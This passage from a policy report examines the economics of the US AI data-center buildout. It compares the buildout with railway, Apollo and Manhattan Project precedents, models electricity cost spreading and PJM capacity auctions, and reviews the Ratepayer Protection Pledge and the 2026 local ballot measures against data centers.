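The AI buildout looks much more like the private booms in size. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects investment averaging 3.6% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than in the American booms in canals, railroads, electrification, highways and telecoms. British railways took a slightly larger share of Britain's economy. According to Aschenbrenner, private investment in them from 1841 to 1850 totaled about 40% of one year's GDP, or around 4% a year.

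The railway companies raised their own capital, but they needed Parliament to let them buy land from owners who refused to sell. In the United States, the Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local phone markets to more competitors, and telecoms companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars between 1996 and 2001. In both cases the government removed a legal obstacle and left investors to do the building. These cases support AI companies' requests on permits more than they support a national project.

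The history also suggests that investors might lose a great deal of money. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing* (Slok, 2026) reports that telecoms investment peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000, then collapsed and tipped the economy into a mild recession. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that three in four technology booms that needed a physical buildout ended in a bust. In those busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

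An important difference between AI and the past busts is that AI already has paying customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers in service. That revenue would have to grow by 64% a year to cover the cost of the data centers that companies have committed to for the next two years.

A bust would also leave less behind than the earlier ones did. Trains kept running on the tracks after the railway shareholders lost their money, and internet companies later used much of the spare fiber. About two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment, which goes out of date in a few years. If the chips sat idle for five years, most of the investment would be lost, though the power plants and grid connections would still be useful. The railway comparison therefore supports public help with power more than public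 help with chips.

### Apollo as a model for AGI

Chessen and Martell argued in April 2025 that if the United States launches a national AGI project, it should model the project on Apollo, not the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and devoted to a single use, and they argue that a similar AGI project would concentrate power in a few hands and make the public suspicious. They also expect AGI to be a general technology with uses in many fields, and reject the idea that it would be a "wonder weapon" that decides a conflict just by existing.

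Their example of lost trust is nuclear power, which they say has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years. They think public fear of radiation and nuclear power's association with weapons greatly slowed its adoption. Money mattered too, since Warren and Gildea count American nuclear power in the 1970s among the buildouts that went bust.

Their own program would have seven aims:

- spread AI through the economy
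- develop civilian uses, such as health care and personalized education
- fund research into alternatives to today's models
- pay for safety and security research
- build a national store of data, including records of how experts solve problems
- expand energy production, especially nuclear power
- use diplomacy to avoid a dangerous escalation with China

Apollo avoids some of the faults they find in the Manhattan Project. Civilians ran it, and the public could watch the results. An open AGI program would probably earn more trust than a secret one. But openness conflicts with another of their aims, protecting expensive models from theft, and they don't say which parts would stay secret.

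Apollo, like the Manhattan Project, had a single goal, and its useful inventions were by-products. The seven aims look more like the energy research of the 1970s, which had several goals and relied on private customers. Each aim may be worth paying for, but together they lack the clear endpoint that helped Apollo succeed.

Apollo also doesn't show how to avoid a race. President Kennedy chose the Moon partly because he wanted a space program with "dramatic results in which we could win". The Soviet government formally committed to a landing only in 1964, three years after Kennedy announced his goal, so the American program may have helped start the race. That race was fairly safe because a Moon landing didn't threaten anyone. If China's leaders believed AGI could give the United States a decisive military advantage, calling an American AI program peaceful wouldn't reassure them much.

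Chessen and Martell write that both programs took about 0.4% of GDP annually, but that was their share in the peak year, and they took less in most years. Chessen and Martell don't propose a budget of their own.

### Races against rivals who were behind

Advocates often mention the threats that started these programs but rarely ask whether the threats were real. The United States began work on the atomic bomb because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938.

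By the summer of 1942, however, German officials had concluded that a bomb couldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and they limited the work mostly to small-scale reactor research. Over the next two years the American project grew to more than 100,000 workers. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb, but the American project continued. It tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States used the weapon against Japan.

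The "missile gap" was a false alarm. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence analysts estimated that it could have several hundred long-range missiles within a few years. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. In September 1961, with the help of photographs from the first spy satellites, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967.

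In both cases the program continued after the fear that had justified it was gone. Officials had found other reasons to continue, and thousands of people were already at work. An American AI project might also continue after good evidence emerged that China was not racing toward AGI, unless the law that created the project specified what evidence should end it.

These cases don't show that the United States was wrong to act. A German bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one justified spending 0.4% of GDP. They also don't show that fears about rivals are usually exaggerated. In mid-1949, American intelligence thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

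The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only about four years despite an enormous head start, partly because spies inside the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union catch up. This counts against the claim that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. An AGI might let its owner move faster than a few bombs let the United States move, but its weights would be easier to copy than a bomb factory.

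Better information would have cost each country little compared with what it built. The spy satellites cost far less than the missiles, and they would have been even more valuable a few years earlier. A government worried about Chinese AI could spend more on tracking chip production and large clusters before it commits to a wartime-scale buildout.

### What carries over to AI

The Manhattan Project's methods would suit a much smaller AI project than most advocates want. The government could order a few highly secure data centers for defense work, with a fixed size and opening date. It would be the only customer, and everyone could tell whether the project had succeeded. If the commission on China was right that security uses of AI need little infrastructure, such a project might not need many of the country's chips and turbines.

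A general buildout lacks those advantages. It serves private companies that compete with one another, and there is no obvious point at which they will have enough compute. Apollo's costs fell once engineers had designed and tested the rockets, whereas each new AI cluster would cost several times as much as the one two years before if the trend continues as Aschenbrenner expects.

Some methods from the past would still help. Advance orders, like those for vaccines, could persuade a manufacturer to build another transformer factory. Where shortages are severe, a government could add up what everyone needs before deciding whose orders to fill first, as the War Production Board eventually did. It could also remove legal obstacles to building power lines, much as Parliament did for railways.

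All of these need capable officials, and an ambitious goal doesn't make a program fast without the staff and money to match. NASA's workforce grew from roughly 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 by 1964 (Dreier, 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*). In 2025, about one in five NASA employees left. Artemis, NASA's current Moon program, has averaged about $6 billion a year since 2017, compared with a peak of roughly $42 billion for Apollo in today's money, and its first landing is planned for 2028.

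Ending a mobilization can be hard even when everyone agrees on the goal. Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, wanted to let some factories resume making civilian goods as war orders fell in 1944. The army feared this would weaken the war effort and forced him out that summer. An AI buildout will have no surrender or Moon landing to mark its end, so its supporters should say in advance when the special powers would lapse.

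## Who pays and what is displaced

Americans paid for mobilization in the Second World War through taxes and war bonds, and they went without some goods. Private companies are paying for most of the AI buildout so far, but it is already raising other people's electricity bills. A government in a hurry could raise those bills further by building power infrastructure for customers who never arrive. It could also shift investors' losses onto taxpayers and take equipment and workers from everyone else.

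### How a utility spreads its costs

In many states a single regulated company owns the power plants, the transmission lines and the local wires. It forecasts demand, builds to meet it and asks a state commission to approve the spending. Each year it adds up its fuel, wages and taxes, a share of the cost of its plants and lines, and a permitted return on its investment. It then divides the total among households, businesses and factories, mainly by how much electricity each group uses and adds to peak demand. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that customers carry much of the long-term risk under this system because approved costs go into their rates.

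Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh and has to recover $1.2 billion in costs each year, so its average price is 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. It spends $3 billion on power plants and lines for a data center that will use another 5 TWh a year. That adds $300 million a year in fixed costs, plus $150 million for fuel if the data center runs. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity all customers pay the same price.

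| Case | Cost to recover from rates | Sales | Average price | Yearly bill for a household using 10,000 kWh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the project | $1.2 billion | 10 TWh | 12 cents | $1,200 |
| The data center arrives | $1.65 billion | 15 TWh | 11 cents | $1,100 |
| It never arrives and owes nothing | $1.5 billion | 10 TWh | 15 cents | $1,500 |
| It never arrives but pays 80% of the new fixed costs | $1.26 billion | 10 TWh | 12.6 cents | $1,260 |

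Data centers make power cheaper for everyone by helping to pay for the existing grid. But if a planned data center is never built, households pay 25% more to cover power plants they don't need.

A contract with a minimum charge prevents most of the damage, but only if the developer signs it before the utility builds, stays solvent and stays long enough. Beer and colleagues describe contracts of five to 15 years or more. If the plants and lines take 20 years to pay off and the data center leaves after ten, half of the $3 billion is still outstanding.

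### When everyone pays the price of the last plant

In other states, including New Jersey and Illinois, independent companies own most of the power plants and sell electricity through a market. PJM, the Mid-Atlantic grid operator, also holds capacity auctions, in which it pays plants to be available at peak times. Every successful plant gets the same price, which depends on the most expensive plant the grid needs.

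Suppose a grid needs 100 GW, and the owner of the most expensive plant it needs asks for $50 per megawatt per day. New data centers then need another 5 GW, and the owners of the only plants left ask for $300. The price rises to $300 for all 105 GW. The data centers pay about $550 million a year, while everyone else's annual bill rises from $1.8 billion to almost $11 billion. Most of the extra money goes to the owners of plants that were already running.

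PJM's actual prices have moved almost this much. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a study for New Jersey's utility regulator by Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), reports that they rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 a year later, and reached $325 in the latest auction, for 2028-29. A price cap is holding them down. Power Magazine reports that without the cap, the latest auction would have cost $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion, and the price around Chicago would have been $776.69.

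PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the latest capacity auction's cost to data centers (Howland 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). BTW Media reports that the monitor attributes $29.4 billion to them over the last four auctions, or 46% of the total. A study by Beer and colleagues, funded by the data center industry, found that load growth, mostly from data centers, caused about half of the first big price jump. The two shares measure slightly different things, but it is reassuring that an industry-funded study and the market monitor reached such similar figures.

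Consumers for Better Grid's *Real Solutions Rising Bills*, a campaign site, puts the June 2025 increase in household bills at $16 to $20 a month from all causes. If data centers account for about half of that, they added $8 to $10 a month.

### Where bills have risen

The evidence that data centers raise electricity prices is much weaker outside PJM. Adjusted for inflation, average US electricity prices were 3% higher in 2025 than in 2019 and 6% lower than in 2010, according to Utility Dive's summary of work by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

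| Place | What happened to prices | Likely role of data centers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas and Virginia | Among the smallest increases, despite the largest growth in demand | They probably helped spread fixed costs |
| California and New York | Among the largest increases, while demand fell | Small; wildfire prevention was a major cause in California |
| New Jersey | Average bills rose 17-20% in 2025 | Large, through PJM's auctions |
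| Illinois | Supply prices for the two main utilities' customers are 29-50% above those of two years ago | Large, through two regional auctions |

The Illinois figures come from *Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman 2026), written for a consumer group. Virginia is also in PJM, but its largest utility owns many power plants, which protects customers from part of the auction price.

Beer and colleagues found "no evidence" that other customers have subsidized data centers in the past, but they count a subsidy only when a customer pays less than the costs it causes. They accept that new demand can raise market prices for everyone without any subsidy. They also rely mostly on historical data, and PJM's high prices began to affect bills only in June 2025.

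Some households can face hardship even when the average cost is small. A third of households earning under $50,000 spend at least 5% of their income on electricity, and bills have risen as a share of income since 2023, especially for the poorest fifth.

High prices have not yet brought enough new power plants, which would eventually lower prices again. PJM's auction for 2027-28 secured a reserve margin of 14.4%, against a target of 20%, and PJM blamed data center growth and "global supply chain friction". Customers are therefore paying much more without getting much new supply, and a federal program that added demand faster than turbines arrive would prolong this.

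### One project, several requests

A developer looking for a site doesn't know which utility can connect it first, so it has reason to apply to several. Suppose it wants to build one 1 GW campus and applies to five utilities. Because applications are often confidential, each utility adds 1 GW to its forecast without knowing about the other four applications. A regional planner who adds up the forecasts gets 5 GW. Even if every utility assumes that half its applicants will drop out, the total is still 2.5 GW.

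These phantom projects can raise bills before anyone builds anything, because PJM normally buys capacity about three years ahead, based on forecasts. In the auction example, the 5 GW that raised the price for everyone could have come from five applications for the same campus.

PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW in 2030. Lahvis and colleagues find that doubts about such forecasts deter investors in new power plants. An inflated forecast can therefore raise prices and also discourage investors from building the plants that would lower them. PJM's shrinking emergency purchase gives some idea of how large forecast errors can be.

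Utilities increasingly ask developers for deposits and proof that a project is ready. This discourages duplicate applications if developers lose money when they withdraw. Federal regulators could also require developers to disclose every application for the same project.

A crash program would give developers more reason to file duplicate applications. If the government offered fast connections in ten special zones, a sensible developer would apply in all ten. Officials might then take the large number of applications as proof that the country needed more zones.

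### Debt backed by chips

The biggest builders used to pay for data centers mostly out of their profits, but they are now borrowing heavily. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. Both companies then look healthier than they would with only their outside customers, and trouble at one quickly hurts the other.

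The largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the Bank of England puts these companies' potential exposure at slightly over $4 trillion, counting debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. Google alone has promised $924 billion in future purchases, according to Fitzgerald. Meta has agreed to lease data centers in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, but it is putting up only 20% of the money, and other investors are supplying the remaining $33 billion or so.

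Chips are poor security for long loans because they lose value quickly. Suppose a 1 GW data center costs $38 billion, Epoch AI's estimate, with $25 billion for computing equipment and $13 billion for the building and power supply. The owners put in $13 billion and borrow $25 billion. Two years later, AI demand falls and the tenant stops paying. The owners have repaid $5 billion and still owe $20 billion.

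Chips with a four-year life have lost half their value by then, and a glut could easily halve it again, to about $6 billion. If the rest of the site sells for $7 billion, the lenders recover $13 billion of their $20 billion and the owners lose everything they put in.

With a government guarantee, taxpayers would cover the lenders' $7 billion loss, or $175 billion if half the sites in a 50 GW program failed this way. A guarantee would also give lenders less reason to check whether the tenant could pay. The administration ruled out such guarantees in 2025, so for now shareholders and lenders would take most of these losses.

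That is the best reply to fears of a government-made bubble, but it supports leaving the financing private. Ordinary people would still suffer in a crash, through their pensions and through banks that became reluctant to lend. The Bank of England also finds that high public debt is reducing governments' ability to respond to shocks, which is when a guarantee would come due.

### What other buyers lose

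Workers and equipment are limited in the short run, so an electrician who wires a data center isn't wiring a hospital. If AI is worth more to people than whatever it displaces, the electrician's time is better spent on the data center, and a market moves workers there by offering higher wages.

Data centers already compete well for scarce equipment. Using the Institute for Progress's figures for capital costs, a site with 100,000 chips loses about $3 million each day they sit idle. Its owner can pay far above the usual price to get a transformer a month early, while a small-town utility replacing a broken one probably can't. A priority rating would move the data center up the queue without making it pay that premium. The rating would help most when the data center's owner wasn't willing to outbid the other customer, but that is also when the case for displacing that customer is weakest. Someone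 who believes in a short timeline and a lasting advantage can answer that the price leaves out the benefit to national security, but then the government should be able to explain which projects provide that benefit.

The effects also reach buyers unconnected to data centers. Lahvis and colleagues report that heavy demand for equipment has significantly raised the cost of new gas plants. An energy executive quoted by Utility Dive says a factory in PJM's territory with 10 MW of demand will probably pay about $70,000 a month for capacity in 2028, up from about $6,000 in 2024. Such an increase conflicts with the government's goal of bringing manufacturing back.

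AI investment also competes for savings. The Bank of England thinks this demand for capital may be pushing up real interest rates worldwide, though it doesn't say by how much. An increase of even a tenth of a percentage point would eventually cost US taxpayers $30 billion a year on roughly $30 trillion of federal debt.

Climate targets are the other likely loss. Running Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster on efficient gas plants would emit a little over 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, around 7% of current US energy emissions, without counting methane leaks. The plants could keep emitting for decades after the first chips wore out, even if AGI never came. Dropping the targets would also achieve little if timelines are very short, since most large turbines ordered now would arrive too late.

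### Charging data centers for what they use

Many of the costs to other electricity customers are avoidable. Beer and colleagues count at least 38 special tariffs for very large users since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026. The tariffs combine measures such as:

- upfront payment for the lines and substations that serve only that customer
- a minimum charge, often 70% to 90% of the capacity the customer reserved
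- fees for leaving before the contract ends
- deposits or other security in case the customer fails

These rules deal well with planned data centers that never arrive. Most of the rules are too new for anyone to know how they would perform in a slump, as Beer and colleagues acknowledge. They also do little about auction prices, because a data center can pay for its own substation and still push up the price of every megawatt in the region. PJM's market monitor has a better remedy for that problem. It would require new data centers either to bring their own generation or to pay for it through separate 15-year contracts.

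Power plants and lines can keep their value if AI disappoints, as supporters of a buildout also point out, but this depends on where they are. PJM is short of reserves, so other customers there would quickly use the power from a plant whose data center was no longer needed. At the small utility in the earlier example, other customers would take about 20 years to use up the spare 5 TWh if their demand grew by 2% a year. A substation built for a single campus may never have another use. Public money is therefore safest in large grids that are short of reserves, and riskiest in the remote places that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for data centers.

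### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The federal government's main answer to rising electricity bills is the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), a set of five commitments from technology companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House in March 2026. In July it expanded to include 23 governors, more than 150 electricity sellers and 29 data center developers, according to MeriTalk.

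| Subject | What companies agree to do | What the text leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generation | Build, bring or buy new power for their data centers and pay its full cost | When the new power has to be running |
| Lines and upgrades | Pay for all the new delivery infrastructure their sites require | Who decides which upgrades a site caused |
| Unused power | Negotiate separate rates and pay them whether or not they use the power | How many years the payments last |
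| Jobs | Hire and train local people | How many |
| Reliability | Offer backup generation during shortages "whenever possible" | Who judges what is possible |

Engadget's *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers* points out that the pledge isn't legally binding. The pledge also sets no penalty for breaking it, and the governors promise to carry it out only "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". David Sacks still described it as a pledge that data centers "would not increase electricity prices for residential consumers", according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026).

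A company could keep every commitment in the pledge and still raise prices. If its data center opens in 2028 and its new gas plant in 2031, it draws on existing supply for three years and pushes up the auction price. The pledge is also weakest in PJM's territory, where it matters most, because the governors of only four of the 13 states there have signed it (Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia). The governors of New Jersey, Illinois, Pennsylvania, Maryland and Virginia have not.

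The promises become enforceable when a utility writes them into a contract or tariff that state regulators approve. The pledge may help at that stage, since regulators can quote it to a company that objects to a minimum charge. A federal program could do more by making such a contract a condition of public land, loans or priority.

### The November ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

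| What voters did | Measures |
| --- | --- |
| Approved full or partial bans | 17 |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved non-binding statements of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected rezoning, new permitted uses or negotiating terms for data centers | 6 |
| Rejected non-binding statements of support | 7 |
| Rejected a review requirement (Harwood) | 1 |

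Voters had taken the same side in all six local measures earlier in the year. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of the expansion among their concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental groups had fought for years.

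These 41 contests aren't a fair sample of the country, since measures usually reach the ballot where people are already angry, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. *Today's midterm elections have big implications for the future of AI* (Kahn, 2026) also cites a count of projects disrupted by local opposition, which found at least 45, worth about $68 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. "Disrupted" can mean delayed as well as canceled, so the lasting loss is probably smaller.

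A local ban on data centers can protect a town from noise and pollution but does little for its electricity bills. As Sherman points out, utilities spread delivery costs across their whole territory, and capacity auctions cover several states. If the developer moves to the next county, bills in the town that refused it rise nearly as much, and the town gets none of the tax revenue. Regional rules on cost would address the complaint about bills much better than local bans do.

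Even a temporary refusal hurts a policy that depends on speed. A six-month moratorium adds a quarter to a third to the 18 to 24 months that Anthropic allows for construction, and a ban forces the developer to find another site. The federal government could avoid some of these votes by using its own land or asking Congress to override local rules. That might save a particular site, but it would confirm the fear of losing local control, and opponents could still fight the power lines and rate increases at the state level.

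Developers could instead try to win local consent, which looks cheap compared with the cost of delay. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Kahn that companies should first explain their plans and invest in a community, and go elsewhere if it really doesn't want them. In Piqua, Ohio, the mayor and two commissioners faced a recall vote on November 3 for supporting Meta's planned site of up to 1.4 GW. Piqua has about 20,000 people, and paying every resident of a town that size $5,000 a year would cost about $100 million annually. That is less than 1% of the yearly capital cost of a 1 GW data center, based on the Institute for Progress's figures.

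The companies could afford to compensate the wider region too. The capacity costs that PJM's monitor attributes to data centers average a little over $7 billion a year, about 1% of what the four largest builders plan to invest in 2026. A developer might spend several months negotiating such payments, but it can lose the site if it loses a referendum.
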